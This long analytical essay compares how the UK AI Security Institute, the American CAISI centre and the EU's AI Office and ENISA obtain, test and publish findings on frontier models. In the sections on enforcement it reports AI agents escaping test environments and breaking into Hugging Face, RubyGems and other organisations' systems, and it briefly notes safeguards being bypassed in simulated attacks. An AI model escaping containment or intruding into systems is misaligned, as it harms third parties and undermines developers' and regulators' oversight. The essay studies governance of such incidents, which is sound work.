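In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies had told the Commission privately before they went public. They did so days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

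This is some evidence that developers tell regulators more than they have to, but it is fairly weak, because both companies were about to publish the news anyway and the AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about an earlier escape in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required. The duty to report was in force, but it was not enough on its own to get the information to the Commission, which could not yet impose fines. OpenAI may have thought the incident was too minor to report or not covered by the law.

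The AI Office also judged the documents that both companies had voluntarily disclosed about the July incidents to be insufficient and sent formal requests for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. This does not prove that the companies concealed anything, because an honest document written for the public or for other security researchers can still omit what an investigator needs to assess compliance.

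The reports differ on when the Commission sent these questions. Euronews links the AI Office's formal requests to the July incidents, while Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says that in October the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company. The Commission most likely sent general security questions in August and then, in October, more specific questions about the incidents.

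The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November, about four months after the companies' public announcements. UK AISI had needed about a week to report on Mythos, but the two tasks are hardly comparable, because the institute had a model to test, while the AI Office was asking for facts that only the developers had.

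By early December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Mint. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI had offered Brussels a model without being asked and had reported the Hugging Face attack privately, yet it now faced a possible fine. Another developer might conclude that cooperation offers little protection. But the attack was public and serious enough that the Commission would probably have investigated it regardless of how OpenAI behaved. The effect on candour will be clearer once OpenAI has handled another incident, especially one that nobody else knows about.

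### Whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. Euronews reported the dispute in October 2026 in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act exempts development and testing, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

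Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built like a product law. It relies on concepts such as placing something on the market, which fit awkwardly with a model that has interacted with real systems but that no customer can use. Four members of the European Parliament have warned that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

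The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, though it could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

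On this reading, the Commission's powers depend on whom a model harms. They would not cover the OpenAI model's breach of Australia's health portal unless it also affected Europe, although the breach shows just as much about what the model can do either way. They would also not cover an escape that staff stopped before it reached anyone.

Mint's sources suggest the Commission could also argue that the incidents show the company failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that an escaped agent counted as a product, because the breach would be the company's poor assessment. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to the model before release.

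Both companies answered the Commission's questions, so the dispute may reach a court only if the Commission issues an order or a fine. If the narrower interpretation wins, Brussels will depend on voluntary reports to learn much of what happens inside laboratories, as London does. The AI Act's scientific panel has already told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article.

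### Whether regulatory status caused the delay

The simplest explanation of the Mythos case is that Anthropic trusted a research institute with its model but did not want to give it to a future regulator. The timing fits this explanation, because UK AISI, which could not fine Anthropic, had the model in April, when the Commission, which would soon be able to fine the company, had only held meetings. The Next Web described the new EU powers as a way to demand access that Anthropic had been reluctant to give voluntarily.

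The best evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI offered the Commission a model in the same month, under the same law and facing the same future fines. The Commission's status as a regulator did not deter OpenAI, so it can't by itself explain Anthropic's reluctance. The two companies may have weighed the risk differently, or Anthropic may have been more worried because its model was more dangerous.

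Lacking regulatory powers was not enough to secure access either. Japan, Canada, France and Singapore also set up institutes without the power to punish developers. If CEPA is right that UK AISI was the only foreign body with access to Mythos in April, none of these institutes had it then. Business Standard reports only that UK AISI was "among the first" outside the US to get access, but neither account suggests that Anthropic shared the model with research-only institutes in general.

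American restrictions are the best-documented cause of the summer delay. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed permission, and the White House limited foreign access. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could arise again. Restrictions on all foreigners would also explain why neither UK AISI nor ENISA received Mythos 5.1, which is hard to explain by their different powers.

The restrictions explain the first weeks less well, however, because UK AISI already had Mythos in April and the reports first mention the need for American permission around the start of June. Either the restrictions came later or Washington made an exception for Britain. CEPA attributes the institute's strong partnership with the US government to Britain's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network of five English-speaking countries.

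Regulation may also have affected the EU's access indirectly, through its relations with Washington. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. If the White House sees Brussels as hostile to American technology companies, it has less reason to help the EU obtain their best models. But Mint reported that the administration was said to oppose sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general, and these accounts don't show that it singled out the EU.

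Technical capacity probably mattered, although the evidence is indirect. UK AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) puts the unit at just over 40 people in June, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for late July. Anthropic could therefore expect more useful findings from UK AISI.

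Security is a related concern. In May, Regnier could give no details of how the Commission would protect its access to a model, and the Commission had not yet settled who would receive OpenAI's model. This is a plausible reason for Anthropic to hesitate, but none of the reports cites Anthropic as giving it, and OpenAI made its offer despite similar worries.

Existing relationships best explain London's speed. UK AISI had been working with Anthropic for almost two years and had recruited staff from leading laboratories, which CEPA says helped build trust. When Mythos arrived, it and Anthropic could use familiar procedures, while Brussels and Anthropic had to agree on the type and scope of access. A difference in relationships may also explain why OpenAI gave London earlier access to Astra while cooperating with Brussels.

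These relationships depend partly on the institute's design. If Araujo and colleagues are right that a lack of powers makes cooperation easier, UK AISI's lack of powers helped it build the trust it benefited from in 2026, even if Anthropic did not consider fines when it shared Mythos. The institute also had money, political support and skilled staff from an early stage, so its lack of powers is not the only explanation.

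The case is not a fair test of compulsion, because the EU's powers did not begin until August. Before then, the Commission could only ask for the model, as UK AISI did. The delay between April and July may show how hard it is for a future regulator to get voluntary access, but it is not evidence of how well a regulator does once it can demand a model.

ENISA obtained Mythos 5 within six weeks of 2 August. The new powers may have strengthened the Commission's negotiating position, but the White House had also eased its restrictions. Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and according to Clubic the Commission did not say whether political pressure had influenced the outcome. The reports describe a negotiated arrangement, and the Commission does not appear to have used its power to compel access to a model. Clubic treats the tests as an early application of Article 55 of the AI Act, but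 that article mainly sets out developers' duties.

Fear of regulation may have contributed to the delay before late May, the least documented period, but American restrictions and the lack of an established relationship explain more of what followed.

### Why ENISA received the models

The AI Office supervises developers, but ENISA received the models, so the EU obtained hands-on access through a technical agency that could not itself punish the companies under the AI Act. The British arrangement was somewhat similar.

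This fits the theory that developers prefer to deal with bodies that can't punish them, particularly since Anthropic itself proposed ENISA. But members of the European Parliament had also asked for ENISA in May. Mythos was worrying mainly because of its hacking capabilities, and a cybersecurity agency was the natural choice to test them. In OpenAI's case the Commission was considering several recipients, including the AI Office, so it may have preferred ENISA too.

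ENISA could also pass its findings to the Commission. The agency already supports the cybersecurity unit in DG Connect, and the Commission announced the access to Mythos 5. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic obtained a promise that ENISA would keep its results from the AI Office. Unless it did, the AI Office could use the findings to decide what to ask for next, and Anthropic would have gained little protection by dealing with a different body.

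The choice of ENISA probably limits what the EU can learn. A cybersecurity agency can judge whether a model finds flaws in a hospital's network, but it is not an obvious place to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. UK AISI tests for both cyber and biological risks. To examine the biological risks of Mythos itself, the EU would need the AI Office or outside experts to test the model. Either Anthropic would have to agree to further access or the Commission would have to demand it.

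## Who each body answers to and what it publishes

A government body can test a model thoroughly and still tell the public, or even the rest of the government, little about it. Developers can pressure the body by withholding their models. Politicians can dismiss its director, cut its budget or forbid it to publish. A body may resist one group and give way to the other, so its independence from each needs to be examined separately.

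### The American centre and the White House

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same", because it would still test models and make voluntary agreements with developers.

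Its intended partners changed more. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) points out that the old institute's mission was to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society. The new centre would instead be "industry's primary point of contact". Oduro also recalls that outside groups had struggled from the start to be heard. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security.

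Politics also affected what staff studied and published. Early in 2025, staff were told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. NIST also shelved a finished report on an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems malfunction. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) attributes this to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies.

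The centre took its present name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The duties NIST lists under the new name match the 2025 list in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

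The centre's directors changed more often than its duties did. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and left four days later at the White House's request. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that the White House had only then realised he had worked at Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

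The White House can remove the centre's director within a week, so the director has little protection from politicians, whatever the motive for removing Burns. His removal could be defended as a precaution against capture, since he might have favoured his old employer. However, the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, kept his post even though he once led alignment work at OpenAI, and the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

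White House officials were also gaining a direct role in running the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly. CNA relayed this in October, along with a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November, describes informal reporting lines that were probably part of the same arrangement.

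The centre's testers had little influence on policy in the first half of 2026. The centre had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It seems to have tested the model days before it went offline because of the restrictions, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

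Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer adds $5 million, half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. This is why Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

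A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't necessarily stop the White House from choosing its director or holding back its reports.

### What the centre still publishes

The Commerce Department announced the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the White House had ordered its removal, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

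The same people said Cairncross and other officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary cyber tests. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

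Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. When the Associated Press asked about them in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the director of national intelligence, and to a study of risks the president had commissioned.

However, the centre still published some reports. NIST lists three assessments of models that came out after the June instruction, and all the models are Chinese. Its list includes the following reports on named models.

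| Model | Developer | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic, US | November 2024, with UK AISI |
| o1 | OpenAI, US | December 2024, with UK AISI |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 2026, after tests in April |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026, with UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 17 September 2026 |

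The GLM-5.2 report appeared before the White House had finished the framework that the June order called for, so the halt had not expired. Officials probably made an exception for foreign models. The centre also seems to have stopped publishing full reports on American models long before anyone told it to, so the June instruction may have changed less for the public than the news stories suggest. But it did remove the centre's freedom to resume publishing those reports.

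The exception is politically convenient. Z.ai releases its models' weights, so the centre can test them without the company's permission. Critical reports on Chinese models also serve the centre's mandate to assess foreign competitors, and they are useful to American companies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own warning about GLM-5.3, cited the centre's assessment. It reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. The centre's findings on Chinese models may be sound, but they reveal little about how the centre would treat a developer whose cooperation it needs.

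Some of its work reaches the public through companies. Scale AI developed a set of 600 chemistry questions with the centre and published it as DualChem. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a risk of misuse. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but it came from a company that builds tests for businesses as well as governments.

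Developers publish some government findings in their own launch documents. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, it may have reported its findings through classified channels, or the companies may have left them out.

### The unpublished testing framework

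Outsiders know even less about the new cyber tests. In September, CBS News found no indication of when the White House would release the framework it had completed in August. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". If another company says nothing, the public can't tell whether its model did well, did badly or never went through the tests.

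On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to advanced models. They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

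There is a case for some secrecy. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the tests mainly give the government a head start on new abilities, including ones it might use in its own cyber operations. It also argues that the government has little to hide, because probably no one can yet certify a model as safe. But publishing the test questions would spoil them, since developers could train their models on the answers.

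But those arguments don't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what criteria officials apply. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for keeping only the dangerous details secret. Otherwise, people may suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and political revenge when they block one.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest developers have read the framework, while most makers of open-source models have not. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. For now, the companies being reviewed know more about it than the public it is supposed to protect. A smaller developer might not know which capabilities would put its model under review.

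### London's ministers, testers and business partners

Ministers also control the British institute's remit. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has no statute of its own, so ministers could do this without asking Parliament. Washington made a similar change to its own institute four months later, though the British institute kept publishing after its change.

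When the government announced the new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It made a similar agreement with OpenAI in July. The science ministry therefore wants these companies' models for testing, their products for public services and their investment in Britain. An official hoping for a new data centre might not welcome a harsh report about the company that would use it. No public evidence suggests that ministers have softened a finding for this reason, but a body outside the ministry would be less exposed to the temptation.

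UK AISI's leaders have close ties to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. These ties probably contribute to the institute's influence across government, which Transformer describes as greater than that of its American counterpart. They might also make it awkward for the institute to contradict Downing Street in public.

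Staff who come from developers create a different problem. UK AISI's recruits from the leading laboratories know how companies train models and where to look for weaknesses, but they may also sympathise with former colleagues or hope to return. Pay makes a return attractive. Kratsios acknowledged to Congress that qualified testers could easily earn more in industry. He wants talented people to join the American centre for "tours of duty". These short postings could attract good people, but a tester may soon be looking for a job at a company whose model they are testing. A waiting period before such moves would reduce the risk but make recruitment harder.

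The detailed terms of UK AISI's tests are private, so outsiders can't tell whether developers may read draft reports, delay publication or demand cuts. Letting developers correct factual errors does the public little harm. A short delay can be sensible, because attackers can exploit a published weakness until the developer repairs it. A veto would be much worse, because the developer could allow only reassuring reports to be published. UK AISI's critical report on GPT-6 Astra makes a general veto seem unlikely, but it doesn't show what the institute may have agreed to leave out.

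### The Commission as promoter and supervisor

The European Commission can demand information, so a developer that dislikes a finding can't simply stop answering questions. This should make the Commission more independent of developers than either institute. The advantage is smaller for unreleased models, where the Commission still relies largely on developers' goodwill.

The AI Office's political independence is harder to judge, because the Commission makes policy as well as enforcing it. The Office is also responsible for helping Europe build and adopt AI, and most of the leading developers it supervises are American. It might treat those companies strictly to make room for European rivals, or be lenient with Mistral AI, a French developer. A case against Mistral would test its impartiality better than the proceedings it is planning against OpenAI and Anthropic.

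Foreign governments can also put pressure on the Commission. Trump threatened tariffs over the Google fine, so a commissioner considering a fine on OpenAI may have to think about car exports as well as model safety. The AI Office's technical staff can't keep such considerations out of a case, because the Office is part of the Commission, which makes the final decision. But the commissioners come from 27 countries and answer to a multiparty Parliament, so no single politician can redirect them as easily as a British minister can redirect a directorate.

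The Commission publishes less about individual models than UK AISI does. Its confidentiality duties cover most of what developers send, and it has not released the answers to its requests for information. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should publish a summary of their Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they write it themselves and can remove sensitive commercial details.

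Enforcement gives officials another reason to withhold test results. If they published a damaging result during a case, the developer could complain that they had reached a judgment before hearing its defence. A final decision might contain better information than a quick test, because its reasoning has to withstand a challenge in court. But by the time the decision is published, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

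### Whether fear of losing access softens findings

Critics of voluntary access argue that a body that can lose access will be lenient with the companies it tests. Only a few developers make the most advanced models, so a dispute with one of them could deprive an institute of much of what it exists to study. Even without orders to hide anything, staff might choose milder words, publish a trend instead of a named result, or postpone an embarrassing question until the next model.

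UK AISI's record is the best evidence against this argument. It published alarming findings about GPT-6 Astra and Mythos and disclosed the July incident in its own tests. Its loss of access in September 2026 is weak evidence that developers punish criticism, because the White House had asked for American agencies to review the models first.

These reports show that an institute without legal powers can publish unwelcome findings, though it may still soften others. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model, and Anthropic itself had drawn attention to Mythos's abilities. Developers would probably be more upset by a finding that they had ignored advice, cut corners or misled the testers. UK AISI's best-known reports make no such accusation against a named company, either because the testers found no such conduct or because they kept the finding private.

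The American centre criticises Chinese models that it can test without permission and publishes little about American ones that it can't. This fits the capture argument, but dependence on developers can't fully explain why the centre publishes little about American models, because UK AISI depends on some of the same American developers and still published the Astra results. For the period after June 2026, the White House's instruction is a simpler explanation.

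In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed preserving the centre's power with administration officials. Its support also has two possible explanations. OpenAI may want to strengthen a tester that it finds friendly, or it may prefer civilian scientists to national security officials. Analysts thought those officials could slow down a launch, according to Hindustan Times. In the second case, OpenAI would be trying to avoid a more intrusive body, much as polluters accept a voluntary agreement to avoid a law.

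A regulator has less reason to fear losing access, but developers can influence it in other ways. It may rely on their explanations because it has too few experts to check them. It may also accept a weak promise to improve because the alternative is years in court against a company with more lawyers. Officials who hope to work in the industry may be lenient whatever legal powers they have. On the other hand, officials who have opened a case may present uncertain test results as stronger than they are to justify a fine.

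A regulator may also have earlier decisions to defend. If it has examined a model and let it stay on the market, evidence that the model is dangerous will embarrass the regulator as well as the developer. UK AISI avoids part of this problem by refusing to certify models as safe. When models misbehaved in its 2026 tests, after an earlier report had found no such behaviour, UK AISI had no earlier approval to justify.

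## How institutes in different countries share what they know

UK AISI may test a model in London that people in Tokyo, Nairobi and Paris start using a week later. Governments there would like to know what the testers found, but few could repeat the tests. How much an institute can tell them depends on where its knowledge came from. Test methods, such as software and advice on scoring, contain few secrets. Results on a model that is already on sale may embarrass its developer, but any skilled tester could obtain them. Findings about an unreleased model are more sensitive, because the developer supplied it on terms that outsiders usually haven't seen.

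Institutes share methods often and openly, and they have tested public models together. They have shared confidential findings in only a few known cases, all involving the UK and the US.

### A network built around methods

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their institutes. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that Germany and Italy, which had signed up in Seoul, would take part only through the EU.

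The AI Office represents the EU in the network. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the founding statement published by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which is broad enough to include a body like the AI Office. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues considered the AI Office the only one of these bodies whose work was explicitly tied to a regulatory process. But the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so for most of the time the network has existed, the other members have been working with a future regulator.

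Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues listed information that members could share at very low risk, including how each country set up its institute, which models deserve testing, what counts as an incident, and the software that runs the tests. They expected institutes to be more careful with details of a model's architecture and with techniques for bringing out its full abilities, because a rival country or company could use these to build a stronger system.

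The network has mostly kept to the low-risk list. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected a focus on the science of testing, which it linked to public trust and the adoption of AI. The network also dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

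In February 2026, the members published principles they agreed on. Under these, evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, report uncertainty and consider different languages. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. They said that openness about methods might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, but did not mention the other difficulty, that a partner might punish the developer.

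The members met again in Seoul in mid-2026 and completed their first guidance document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, keeping settings comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and recording what happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says guidance on agents should follow. It still lists the US and the EU as members, despite the American government's suspicion of regulation and the new powers the Commission was about to gain.

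### What the joint tests used

The members have published three rounds of joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each member's part in them, including who designed the tests and who ran the models. Its count implies that all ten members took part in the first two rounds and nine in the third. It found no published exercise after July 2025.

| Round | Subject | Participants | Models | Main lessons |
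|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | All ten members | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with public weights | Differences in method can affect the results |
| February 2025 | Safeguards across languages, and cybersecurity | All ten members | Two models with public weights in the language tests | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
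| July 2025 | Agents that leak sensitive data, commit fraud or attack computers | Nine members, without the US | Some with public weights and some without | Practical problems in testing agents |

In the pilot round, members ran the same model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and UK AISI's Inspect. They recorded their settings, compared approaches and helped each other fix faulty code. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* concentrates on these lessons rather than the model's scores. This sort of work is useful because two governments can't combine their findings if each has measured something slightly different. For example, the British and American hacking tests of o1 ranked it differently against older models.

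The language tests come closest to a finding that other governments could use. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) analyses nine languages in detail, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and looks at how often safeguards worked, how good the refusals were, and how well automated graders performed. A government whose citizens mostly speak Telugu can learn that a model's good behaviour in English is weak evidence of how it will behave in Telugu. Kenya and Singapore could contribute languages that UK AISI's testers probably didn't speak, so the exchange did not consist only of rich institutes teaching poorer ones.

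*International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) lists the participants in the third round as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). So a body inside a regulator did technical work with research institutes a year before the Commission's powers began.

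None of these rounds seems to have relied on confidential access. Anyone could download the weights of the models in the first round and in the language tests. The third round included models with private weights, but companies sell access to many such models, so including them isn't evidence of a special arrangement. The tasks came from public collections. The AI Office's participation therefore shows that a regulator can develop tests with research institutes, but it reveals little about whether the institutes would show the regulator a damaging result on an unreleased model.

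### Agreements between two governments

Governments are more likely to share confidential findings with one partner than with a larger group. Araujo and colleagues found that many bilateral agreements existed by 2024, mostly among the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan. They said the purposes ranged from exchanging test methods to sharing information collected from developers, including access to models.

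The most important arrangement is the memorandum that the UK and the US announced in April 2024. The two institutes planned to align their approaches, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The governments also said they would share information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems. The announcement didn't cover how they would handle information that a developer had supplied in confidence. That probably depends on the institutes' separate agreements with developers, which are mostly private, because a memorandum between governments doesn't cancel a promise that one of them has made to a company.

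UK AISI shared its pre-release results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute (now CAISI) in June 2024. Anthropic announced this, which suggests that it had agreed to the sharing. For the joint tests later that year, both institutes had access to the models, so neither had to rely on the other for confidential information. Both also contributed to the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model they could test without permission because its weights are public.

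The EU has looser links with institutes in other countries. The American institute and the AI Office held a technical dialogue in July 2024, and Japan has a digital partnership with the EU. There is no public account of UK AISI or the American centre sending the AI Office its findings on an unreleased model, though they may have done so privately. EU confidentiality law provides for exchanges with foreign "regulatory authorities", which makes it awkward for the Office to offer confidential findings in return.

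This matters most to countries whose institutes were not meant to do all their own testing. In 2024, Japan's institute planned to use foreign partners' evaluations and said it would not conduct research and development itself. Araujo and colleagues doubted that the EU or Canada would do the most advanced testing without the UK and the US. If the UK and the US do not share confidential findings, these governments have to wait for a public report or ask the developer themselves.

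### The White House request

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI, the American government's closest partner, until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

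The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Stan quotes the official as saying that the policy applied to every new leading model "because they're American companies". The security concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in widely used software, since a foreign tester might discover them before American agencies have fixed their own computers. But Britain also has many of the same kinds of computers to protect.

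It isn't clear how long the policy had been in place. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, and Kelly reports that British officials speaking to the Financial Times saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. One explanation is that the Americans had already finished testing Astra, which OpenAI had submitted to the US testing process. If so, the policy required the British to wait until the Americans had finished. Waiting can still defeat the purpose of an early test if the American review lasts until shortly before launch.

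Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had played down the problem in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. Those relationships were with developers, whose government was now the obstacle.

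The request had no known legal force. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's article, says the companies had to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House. They had good reason to take the White House seriously. In June, it had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that companies' lists of early partners would need explicit government approval. An official said participation was "voluntary", but the administration had recently blocked two Anthropic models and restored access only after weeks of negotiations.

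Foreign officials couldn't easily judge whether the American tests justified the delay, because the White House kept the testing framework from allies outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the restriction. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had been working with Washington to "retain access" to models for UK AISI before their release. NDTV Profit reports that he had lobbied for the change and credited it to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked.

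Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is limited evidence of a full recovery of access, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, which had already announced Argon at the end of September. The government did not name all the models under test, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

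### Institutional design and the home government

UK AISI was a research-only body before, during and after the request. Its staff and legal status stayed the same, but its access apparently changed twice within about six weeks. The decisions of the developers' home government explain these changes better than any feature of the institute. The EU's cybersecurity agency had also lacked access to Mythos 5.1, so in September neither the UK's institutional design nor the EU's was enough to obtain the model.

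The reporting model from earlier can include this pressure. In the invented example, dealing with a research-only body was worth 1 to the developer. Suppose that ignoring the White House brings a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, perhaps through a delayed launch or a cancelled contract. The average loss is 2, which is more than the developer gains from working with the British testers, so it withholds its AI model from them.

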